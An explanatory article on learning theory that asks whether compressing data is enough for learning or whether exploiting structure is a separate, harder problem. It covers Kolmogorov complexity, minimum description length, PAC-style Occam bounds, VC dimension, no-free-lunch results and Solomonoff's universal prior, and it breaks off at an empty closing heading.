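# Is compact description enough for learning, or is exploiting structure a separate and harder problem?

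## What do "compact description" and "exploiting structure" mean?

A compact description of a body of data records the data in much less space than the data themselves take up. For example, a table of the planets' positions over a century fills a book, but a few equations and the planets' starting positions and speeds are enough to recompute nearly all of it. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of science have long suspected that learning consists of finding such descriptions. This idea is a modern form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the facts equally well.

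Exploiting structure means using a regularity in a problem to solve it with far less computation than blind search, which tries possibilities one after another until something works. For example, a person can use alphabetical order to find a word in a dictionary instead of reading from the first page. The same regularity can often both shorten a description and speed up a search, and researchers disagree about whether these are the same achievement.

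In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data from the programs that print them, giving more weight to shorter programs (the "universal prior"). In 1965, Andrei Kolmogorov independently defined an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints it. Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a practical statistical method in 1978. In 1987, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that a short enough hypothesis that fits enough examples will probably be accurate on new ones. Eric Baum stretched that result into a theory of mind in *What is Thought?* (2004).

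### Counting bits

A program is a finite text in a formal language that a computer can carry out step by step, and it can serve as a description of its output. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop of 43 characters, or about 350 bits, can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program that prints it has to quote it in full. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no discernible order. This regularity is only statistical, but it allows a suitable code to compress the string to roughly 7,200 bits.

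Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a language fixed in advance. The language must be fixed first because someone who had already seen a sequence of coin tosses could choose a language in which a single symbol stands for that sequence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. K(x) depends heavily on the programming language for short strings but much less for long ones, because a program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, and the interpreter has a fixed length. If a Pascal interpreter written in C takes 100,000 bits, then no string's complexity in C can exceed its complexity in Pascal by more than 100,000 bits, however long the string. That difference is negligible for a terabyte of data, but it could outweigh everything else for Grünwald's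 10,000-digit strings. He counts this as one of two reasons why the pure theory is of little direct use in practice. The other is that no program can compute K(x) for every x.

Most strings have no short description, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. Data that compress well are therefore rare among all possible data, and when a learner encounters some, there is usually something to learn.

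### From compression to prediction

A program that reprints old data exactly may be worthless on tomorrow's data. To separate the pattern from the accidents, Rissanen's minimum description length principle, MDL for short, splits the description in two. For a hypothesis H and data D, the total cost is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number it takes to write out the data with the hypothesis's help. MDL is the rule of choosing the hypothesis with the smallest sum.

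Grünwald's lopsided string shows how this works. One hypothesis is that each digit is a 1 with probability one fifth, which takes perhaps ten bits to state. The standard code uses −log2(p) bits for an event of probability p, so each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32. The string's 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros therefore take about 7,220 bits, which brings the total to about 7,230. The hypothesis of a fair coin takes fewer bits to state, but it doesn't shorten the encoding of the data, so the total is about 10,000 bits. At the opposite extreme, a hypothesis could consist of the whole string. Nothing would then remain to encode, but L(H) itself would be 10,000 bits.

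The memorised string fits the data perfectly but doesn't help predict digit 10,001. The one-fifth hypothesis supports guessing 0, which will be right about four times in five. Learning theorists call accuracy on cases outside the training data generalisation, and failure to generalise because of too close a fit overfitting. Grünwald illustrates overfitting with a curve through scattered points. For any n points with distinct horizontal positions, some polynomial of degree n−1 or less passes through every one, but it typically does very badly on a second sample from the same source. A cubic that misses most of the points slightly does better. In MDL terms, the polynomial that fits every point needs too many bits for its coefficients, while a straight line leaves errors that take too many bits to describe.

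### Counting steps

None of these quantities accounts for running time. A program of a few hundred bits still counts as a short description even if it runs for longer than the age of the universe before printing its last digit. To account for time, theorists use time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It is never smaller than K(x), and for some strings it may be far larger.

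Computational complexity theory studies how many steps a problem needs. Aaronson (2011) explains its basic terms in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of size n, it never takes more steps than some fixed polynomial in n, such as n^2. Theorists call such algorithms efficient. An exponential-time algorithm may need 2^n steps. At n = 100, n^2 is ten thousand and 2^n is about 10^30. The convention has exceptions, since an algorithm that takes n^10000 steps counts as efficient even though it is useless in practice, but Aaronson defends it because it has matched practical experience remarkably often.

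P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. Jigsaws and Sudoku are everyday examples. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, which a computer can do easily. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for all of them.

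As of December 2026, it is still an open question whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Almost all complexity theorists assume it does not. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. However, Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computation and that the proof gives no technique for resolving P versus NP.

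NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could do perfectly well on the problems people care about. If they do, those problems must differ from the worst ones in some way that the solvers can use, and people usually call that difference "structure".

Cryptographers need a stronger kind of difficulty, because a code must be hard to break in typical cases, not just rare ones. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n^2 steps, while the best method Aaronson cites for recovering the primes from their product takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would imply P ≠ NP, but proving P ≠ NP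 might not be enough to show that they exist.

### Existence, finding and use

If we measure both bits and steps, we can ask three separate questions about a learner. Does a short description of its data exist? Can the learner find that description? Can the learner use it to solve problems in the time available?

Rubik's cube shows how far a compact description can be from a solution. The rules fit in a few lines. Each of the six faces can make a quarter or half turn, and the aim is to get every face to a single colour. These rules produce about 4.3 × 10^19 positions. Someone who has read only the rules has a complete description of the puzzle but does not yet know how to solve it.

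A short program can solve the cube by trying every single turn, then every sequence of two turns, then of three, until the cube is solved. This program is easy to find, since a novice programmer can write it from the rules in an afternoon, and it is guaranteed to return a shortest solution. But it can take far too long to run. A computer that examined a billion positions a second would need about 1,370 years to go through all the cube's positions once.

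At the other extreme is a table that lists the right next turn for every position. Looking up a move would be almost instantaneous, but the table would fill more than twenty billion gigabytes. Its Kolmogorov complexity is still at most the length of a page or two of code, because the slow program could be adapted to print it, though printing would take millennia. K(x) doesn't count running time, so it can't distinguish a practical solver from one that is too slow to use. People who solve the cube in seconds work in stages, using sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the others where they were, so they need neither the table nor the exhaustive search.

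The cube is a convenient example because its maker supplies the rules. Usually a learner has to find them. If a learner had only a long recording of sticker colours before and after unlabelled turns, a short description of the recording would still exist, but the learner would have to find it. Aaronson stresses that the basic theorem about short hypotheses "gives us no clues" about how to do this; it applies once a learner has found a hypothesis that fits. Finding one may sometimes be infeasible. If the basic assumptions of modern cryptography hold, a short secret key can completely determine a function that no efficient learner can predict from examples, however many it sees.

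### Two positions

On one view, compressing data well is enough for learning. Grünwald reasons that learning is finding regularity and that any regularity permits compression, so the more a learner can compress its data, the more it has learned about them. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this rigorous by showing that compression is "almost always the best strategy" both for choosing a hypothesis and for predicting what comes next. For choosing a hypothesis, the main condition is, roughly, that the data be typical of the hypotheses under consideration. They mean the shortest possible compression, which they acknowledge no general method can compute. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) goes further and recommends general data compression as the way to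 reach general intelligence, on the ground that a compressor good enough for the job must implicitly do the reasoning the job requires.

Someone who holds this view could respond to the cube example by giving the learner a few thousand records of experts solving it, as well as the rules. The best compression of those records will have to include the experts' methods, which are regularities in the records like any others. That seems right for a learner that has the records, but somebody had to discover the methods from the rules before there were any records to compress.

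On the opposing view, exploiting structure is a further and harder requirement. Aaronson opens his essay with a remark by Alan Turing against the assumption that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The rules of the cube determine the solution to every position, just as axioms determine theorems, but a learner with limited time may still be unable to work out the solutions from the rules. Such a learner needs a way to compute them, which compressing the rules further will not provide.

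Baum belongs with this second camp, though he reaches it through Occam's razor. He describes meaning as "the computational exploitation of the compact underlying structure of the world", and conjectures that a program that is compact enough and behaves effectively across enough of the world can only have become so by exploiting that structure. Compactness would then lead to exploitation, but Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, holds that finding such compact programs is NP-hard in any interesting case. He concludes that human programmers have no more hope of writing one by hand than of solving any other huge NP-hard problem that way.

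## Why does a short hypothesis that fits the data predict well?

A short hypothesis that fits a large body of data tends to predict well because there are so few short hypotheses that a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved a theorem to this effect in *Occam's razor* (1987), without assuming that the world is simple.

### The theorem and its proof

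The theorem belongs to a framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a learner has to tell spam from ordinary email. Some unknown rule, the target, gives each email its correct label. The learner sees m labelled emails, drawn independently from the same source, and outputs a hypothesis, which is a rule for labelling any email. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels the next email from that source. The error should be at most ε ("approximately correct"). Since an unlucky sample could mislead any learner, this only has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably").

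Now fix a finite set H of hypotheses before any email arrives. If the learner outputs a member of H that labels all m examples correctly, then its error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the set and ln is the natural logarithm.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) give a short proof in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner can fail only if some bad hypothesis fits the whole sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. H has at most |H| bad members,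 so the probability of failure is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

Description length comes in through |H|. There are only 2^l strings of l bits, so a language in which every hypothesis takes l bits can express at most 2^l of them, and it is enough to have

m ≥ (l ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For hypotheses of 1,000 bits, an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 13,956 examples. There are about 10^301 such hypotheses, but any particular bad one fits that many examples with a probability of at most about 10^−303, so the chance that any bad one fits them all is at most about 1%. Each additional bit of hypothesis length requires about 14 more examples, while cutting the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million requires only 184 more.

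A lookup table that stores every example with its label always fits the data, but it grows as fast as the data. Even at one bit per example, l equals m, and the formula would require m to be at least 0.69m/ε, which is impossible for any error below 69%. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the chapter *Occam's Razor* of their textbook on learning theory, therefore require the hypothesis to grow more slowly than the data, in proportion to m^β for some β below 1. They call a learner that always finds such a hypothesis an Occam algorithm. The hypothesis need not be the shortest one that fits, but if β is close to 1, the number of examples needed becomes very large.

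Real data are noisy, so the best hypothesis may get some training examples wrong. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the bound that allows for this. For hypotheses of l bits, the true error exceeds the error on the training data by at most √((l ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). Keeping that gap within five percentage points for 1,000-bit hypotheses takes about 139,550 examples, ten times as many as before.

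### Small sets of long hypotheses

The proof uses length only to count hypotheses. Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, shows this with a deliberately absurd example. He lists all possible classification rules in order and keeps only those whose serial number is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of data points. With 165 data points, 38 rules remain. The serial number for p = 7 has almost 700,000 digits and takes about 2.3 million bits to write out, and the later ones are far longer. But if one of the 38 rules fits all 165 points, the theorem still gives an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. Shalizi concludes that the guarantee for short rules comes from their scarcity, not their simplicity.

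We can number the members of any set of 2^l hypotheses, however convoluted, and then describe each one in l bits. His rules can be called short in this sense, since "the rule for p = 7" picks one out in a few words. Being short in a language fixed in advance is therefore the same condition as belonging to a small set fixed in advance.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that a learner could equally well restrict itself to the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that such an "anti-Occam" learner often cannot exist, because a language that allows arbitrarily long hypotheses has no longest ones. They add that ordering hypotheses by length has a practical advantage. A small set is useless if nothing in it fits the data, and a learner that knows nothing about the target cannot tell which set of convoluted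 hypotheses to choose. With hypotheses ordered by length, it can start with the shortest and admit longer ones until one fits.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that other orderings with a natural starting point could serve the same purpose. They also agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and cite Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that no "logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". This seems right, because the theorem concerns accuracy on new cases from the same source, and a false hypothesis can be accurate on 95% of them.

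The choice of language can also increase the number of examples needed. If the target is short in one language, but the learner's own language needs a 100,000-bit interpreter to express it, the formula requires about 1.4 million more examples at 5% error. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this dependence on language and argue that learnability depends on how a learner writes its hypotheses. For some logical formulas, finding a hypothesis of the same form as the target is NP-hard, while finding one in a longer form is easy.

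### Infinite sets of hypotheses

Some natural sets of hypotheses are infinite, and the formula does not apply to them. Suppose the examples are points on a map and the target is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Points inside it are positive and points outside it are negative. The sides can lie at any real coordinates, so there are infinitely many rectangles, and most of them have no finite description.

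The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a set of hypotheses is without counting its members. It is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For rectangles it is four. If four points form a diamond, some rectangle will contain any chosen subset of them and leave out the rest. Rectangles can't label five points in every way, because any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains whatever is left over. Because their VC dimension is four, rectangles can produce at most about 4.1 million of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings of 100 points.

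In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning from examples, whatever distribution they are drawn from. By their bound, about 5,100 examples are enough to learn a rectangle with at most 5% error and 99% confidence.

In 1986, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had found another way to count, by compressing the sample instead of the hypothesis. For rectangles, the learner keeps only a leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive example, and its hypothesis is the smallest rectangle that contains them. This rectangle includes every positive example by construction, and it excludes every negative one because it lies inside the target. Four points are therefore enough to recover all the labels. The error can be bounded by counting the ways to choose up to four of the m examples and testing each resulting rectangle on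 the rest. Goldberg and colleagues' form of this bound needs only about 540 examples for the same accuracy and confidence.

Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff later proved that every set with a finite VC dimension d allows compression to a number of examples and extra bits that depends only on d. Their bound grows exponentially with d, and in October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether a size proportional to d is enough.

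### From learning back to compression

These theorems show that a learner that can compress the data can predict. In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse: for many sets of hypotheses, any efficient learner can be used to build an Occam algorithm. They have the learner draw its examples from the sample itself, run it until its hypothesis is wrong on only a few of them, and append a list of corrections. The hypothesis and the list together fit the whole sample and are still much shorter than the data.

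For this to work, the set must be "closed under exception lists", meaning that a hypothesis with a list of exceptions can be rewritten as another, moderately longer hypothesis in the set. Many kinds of logical formula meet this condition, but Li, Tromp and Vitányi (2003) point out in *Sharpening Occam's Razor* that some other classes do not. Another flaw in Board and Pitt's construction was that the length of its output depended on δ, the permitted chance of failure. Keinath-Esmail (2023) showed in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* that the converse holds without this dependence.

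The converse is good evidence that learning and compression are linked, but it guarantees only modest compression. The output must be shorter than the data by a growing factor, though it may be far longer than the shortest hypothesis that fits. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis observe, the result shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for these sets, not that using one is the best way to learn.

### No free lunch

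The no-free-lunch theorems appear to contradict this. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that, averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels to the inputs, every learner is 50% accurate on unseen examples. For example, the eight three-bit inputs can be labelled in 256 ways. Once a learner has seen the labels of five inputs, eight labellings remain possible. For each unseen input, four of them give 0 and four give 1. If all labellings are equally likely, no learner, including one that prefers short hypotheses, does better on average than a coin toss.

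The two results are compatible because the Occam theorem applies only when a short hypothesis fits the data. If coin tosses decide the labels of 13,956 examples, the chance that at least one 1,000-bit hypothesis fits them all is at most 2^−12,956, so the theorem would almost never apply.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. They prove that when labels are random, a classifier can compress them by little more than the number of bits needed to describe the classifier. They then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of two image data sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of several tabular data sets. Most of these label sets shrank too much for chance to be a plausible explanation. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) had already shown that a "free lunch" exists if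 the average over targets gives more weight to those of low Kolmogorov complexity, although the learner it proposed can only be computed in the limit.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats a uniform average as a model of real problems, but it doesn't explain why the data people care about are so compressible. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider that the key question for AI. Low Kolmogorov complexity is also not enough for practical learning. Functions with a short secret key have it, but they can't be learned in practice if they are as secure as cryptographers assume.

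### Is the weakest hypothesis better than the shortest?

The Occam theorem gives the same guarantee to every hypothesis in the set that fits, so it provides no basis for choosing among them. Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that a learner should choose the one that rules out the least. He defines the weakness of a hypothesis as the number of statements in the language that contain it, or the number of ways to make it more specific. The shortest hypothesis may not be the weakest, since "All things are blue crabs" rules out nearly everything and a long sentence may rule out almost nothing.

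Bennett tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each task had 16 eight-bit strings, with four input bits and four output bits in each. A program was given a random selection of the strings and produced the weakest and the shortest logical formulas that fitted them. It then used each formula to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples and counted how often each formula completed all 16 correctly.

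| Task | Strings seen | Weakest formula | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula therefore succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) calls this an improvement of 110 to 500%, but it is actually 10 to 400%. Both extremes come from trials with only six strings, where few formulas of either kind succeeded, and the success rates behind the lower one, 11% and 10%, are well within each other's margin of error. The results with 14 strings are more convincing.

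These results don't conflict with the Occam theorem, which guarantees almost nothing for samples this small. A hypothesis with an error of 5% has about an even chance of fitting 14 random examples, even if it is the only candidate. The experiment does show that, in one small domain and one logical language, the shortest formula was a poor choice when data were scarce.

Bennett also offers a proof that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. That would be surprising given the no-free-lunch theorems, and the proof appears to have a gap. Under its formula, a hypothesis that assumes nothing has a probability of 1 of solving any task. By Bennett's definition, however, a hypothesis solves a task only if it picks out exactly the correct answers, so one that assumes nothing solves only tasks where every possible answer is correct. For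 any given set of questions, each hypothesis picks out exactly one set of answers, so if all tasks are equally likely, every hypothesis should solve the same number of them. The case for choosing the weakest hypothesis therefore rests on the experiments.

In the 2024 paper, Bennett asks why short hypotheses so often generalise well if length isn't the cause. With an unlimited vocabulary, every behaviour could have a one-word name, and all hypotheses would be equally short. Real vocabularies are finite, and Bennett argues that a process that rewards versatility, such as natural selection, will tend to give short forms to the hypotheses that are useful in the most situations. Length and generalisation would then be correlated because the same process shaped both. This explanation is plausible even if weakness is the wrong measure of usefulness. A language in which useful hypotheses are short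 gives a learner a good inductive bias, which is a preference among hypotheses before seeing data.

### Who supplies the hypothesis?

Blumer and colleagues prove that efficient learning is possible whenever a polynomial-time method exists for producing a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations. Goldberg and colleagues put the same condition into a definition. Their "consistent hypothesis finder" is a procedure that takes any labelled sample and returns a hypothesis that fits it. The theorem assumes that the learner already has such a procedure, but finding the hypothesis may be the hardest part of learning.

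Sometimes an algorithm can quickly find a hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a weighted vote adds up the weights of the features present in an email and calls it spam when the total passes a threshold. If the target is a weighted vote, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. But Kearns and Vazirani warn that computing the shortest hypothesis that fits is often hard. The bound on m, like K(x), ignores running time.

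A learner with 13,956 labelled emails has enough data to trust a 1,000-bit hypothesis that fits them. But if it can find one only by trying all 10^301 candidates, at a billion per second, the search could take about 10^292 seconds.

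## What do the Solomonoff and Kolmogorov priors guarantee?

The Occam theorem requires a learner to fix its set of hypotheses in advance but doesn't specify which set to choose. Solomonoff proposed including every computer program and giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can run a predictor built this way, but it would learn any pattern that a computer can generate, and its total error would stay below a fixed limit.

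### Weighing every program

Imagine feeding coin tosses into a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The machine reads its input one bit at a time and prints its output as it goes, without ever erasing any. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the probability that the output begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where l(p) is the length of program p. The sum runs over every program that makes the machine print x, whether or not it prints more afterwards. Each program ends at the last bit the machine reads before it finishes printing x, so the sum counts no series of tosses twice. M is the universal prior. The predicted probability that a 0 comes next is M(x0)/M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print x and then 0.

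The real sum has infinitely many terms, but a toy machine with only two kinds of program shows how it works. If the first bit is 1, the machine copies the rest of its input to its output. If the first bit is 0, the next two bits give a length from one to four, and the machine reads a block of that length and repeats it forever. Three programs can print 0101, and three can print 01010101.

| Program | Bits to print 0101 | Weight | Bits to print 01010101 | Weight |
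|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 5 | 1/32 | 9 | 1/512 |
| Repeat 01 | 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 1/32 |
| Repeat 0101 | 7 | 1/128 | 7 | 1/128 |

Both repeating programs continue with 0. The copying program needs another coin toss for each new digit, so half its weight goes to 0 and half to 1. After 0101, the probability of a 0 is 7/9, or 78%. After 01010101, it is 41/42, or 98%, because the copying program is now four bits longer while the repeating programs are the same length as before.

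If the ninth digit is 1, neither repeating program fits, and the toy machine can only give each later digit a probability of one half. A universal machine would still have other programs that fit, such as one that repeats 010101011. It can also predict sequences that mix order and chance. Vitányi and Li describe a sequence that alternates the digits of π with random decimal digits. With enough data, the universal prior predicts each digit of π with near certainty and gives each possible value of a random digit a probability close to one tenth.

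### The single shortest program

A simpler rule keeps only the shortest program and gives x the weight 2^(−K(x)). For a complete finite string this makes little difference, because the total weight of all programs that print exactly x and then halt is within a constant factor of the weight of the shortest one.

It can matter more for prediction. After 0101, the toy machine has two shortest programs. One is certain to continue with 0, and the other is equally likely to continue with 0 or 1. In an example from Vitányi and Li, a coin has a 2/3 chance of being a type that lands heads 1/3 of the time, and a 1/3 chance of being a type that lands heads 2/3 of the time. The best single hypothesis puts the probability of heads at 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average, 4/9.

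Vitányi and Li prove that such differences usually fade as the data grow, if the data come from a computable source (a random process whose probabilities a program can calculate). With enough data, the most probable continuation is almost always the one that adds least to the length of the shortest program. The exceptions are sequences that are not typical of their source.

They also compare two ways to choose a hypothesis. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis H by the probability that H gives to the data D, and the best hypothesis has the largest product. This is the same as minimising

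−log2 P(H) − log2 Pr(D|H).

The method they call ideal MDL instead minimises K(H) + K(D|H), where K(D|H) is the length of the shortest program that prints D when given H. The two methods roughly agree if each term in one sum is close to its counterpart in the other. For the first terms to be close, H must be typical of the prior, as every hypothesis is if the prior is the universal one. For the second terms to be close, D must be typical of what H would produce.

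A run of 1,000 heads fails the second condition under the fair-coin hypothesis. It contributes 1,000 bits to the Bayesian sum, but a program of about 17 bits plus a constant can print it. Ideal MDL counts the program's length, so it barely distinguishes a fair coin from one that always lands heads. Practical MDL avoids this mistake because it encodes the data with −log2(p) bits, as the Bayesian sum does.

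Even when both conditions hold, the agreement is only approximate. The hypothesis that ideal MDL selects can be less probable than the Bayesian choice by a factor of up to 2^α, where α is the number of bits needed to describe the prior and the probabilities of the data under the hypothesis. If α is 10, that factor is about a thousand.

### The convergence bound

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that prediction with M has a limited total error. Let μ be the computable source of the data. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the true probability under μ, square it, and average over all the sequences that μ might have produced so far. The sum of these expected squared errors over infinitely many steps is at most

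(ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.

The proof starts from the fact that M includes every computable source. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states this formally as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x. A code based on M therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits than a code based on the true probabilities, however long the data are. This extra length is the sum of the extra lengths at each step. By a standard inequality, the expected extra length at a step, measured with natural logarithms, is at least twice the expected squared error at that step. Converting K(μ) bits to natural logarithms multiplies it by ln 2, and dividing by two gives the bound of K(μ) ln 2 / 2 on the total expected squared error.

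If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the total expected squared error is at most 347. At most 1,386 steps can then have an expected squared error of 0.25 or more, which corresponds to an error of 50 percentage points in the probability. At most 34,657 steps can have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more, which corresponds to 10 points. In a sequence of a billion digits, nearly all the predictions will therefore be very close to the true probabilities.

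But the bound doesn't specify which steps will have large errors. A source might print about a million 0s and then switch to 1s forever. Its program is short, since about 20 bits are enough to specify when to switch. Until then, its output is identical to that of a source that prints only 0s, so the predictor will assign a probability close to 1 to another 0 at the step where the first 1 appears. Vitányi and Li infer from Solomonoff's result that the expected error falls faster than 1/n. A finite total alone doesn't imply this, because it also allows larger errors at longer and longer intervals.

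### No computer can run it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a digit whose probability is no higher than the alternative's. The predictor will never learn this sequence. Because M's predictions converge on every computable sequence, no program can calculate them.

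A computer can still approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer, and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total can only rise, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise, because a program that hasn't printed x so far may still do so. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so successive estimates of it can rise or fall. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses these estimates has to stop somewhere. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

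Legg (2018) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it, however long that takes.

The proof uses Putnam's trick, which is to write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of its guess. This program is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every digit of the program's output wrong. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this output must have complexity above n, so the predictor must be nearly that complex too.

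Legg also shows that this limit is almost exact. A predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n if it contains one number, the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever. For n = 1,000, such a predictor is about 1,021 bits long, plus a constant. Beyond some level of complexity, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and axioms, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular predictor has this ability.

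Legg's theorem allows simple predictors to learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complex its beginning. A sequence that no short predictor can learn must take an extremely long time to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n digits some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits so far.

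This predictor would learn practically any sequence that anyone could generate. But after 100 digits, a single prediction could take about 6 × 10^60 steps. Like the program that solves Rubik's cube by exhaustive search, it is short and easy to write but far too slow to use.

Like K(x), M ignores running time, a gap that Levin search and the speed prior try to fill by charging for time.

### Whose machine?

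The universal prior also depends on which universal machine reads the programs. Suppose we change the toy machine so that a first bit of 1 makes it print 01010101 followed by 1s forever, while a first bit of 0 makes it run the old toy machine on the rest of the input. Every old program becomes only one bit longer, but the probability of a 1 after 01010101 rises from 2% on the old machine to 96% on the new one. If the next digit is a 0, the new program is ruled out and the two machines make the same predictions from then on.

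Defenders of the universal prior emphasise this kind of recovery. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when the data follow a computable pattern without randomness, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But a machine can be designed to make that constant arbitrarily large. If a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors on any sequence.

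The problem is worse for a learner that has to act. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions, and constructed what they call a dogmatic prior. This prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it deviates. As long as the agent expects more than a small reward ε from the policy, it never deviates, and so never learns that deviating wouldn't have this effect. If ε is one thousandth of the maximum reward, making every ordinary program about ten bits longer is enough to create such a prior. A pure predictor can't get stuck in this way, because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted.

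Both priors come from contrived machines, and it is hard to define a natural one to use instead. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by weighting machines according to how briefly they can simulate each other, but the procedure has no stable solution. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations to and from a reference machine, but note that choosing the reference machine raises the same problem.

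Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable and depends on the choice of machine, but there is a standard reply to each objection. Defenders can use computable approximations, and predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth argues that these replies conflict because different computable approximations do not always converge. A defender who uses approximations therefore can't also rely on convergence to answer the objection about the choice of machine.

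### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

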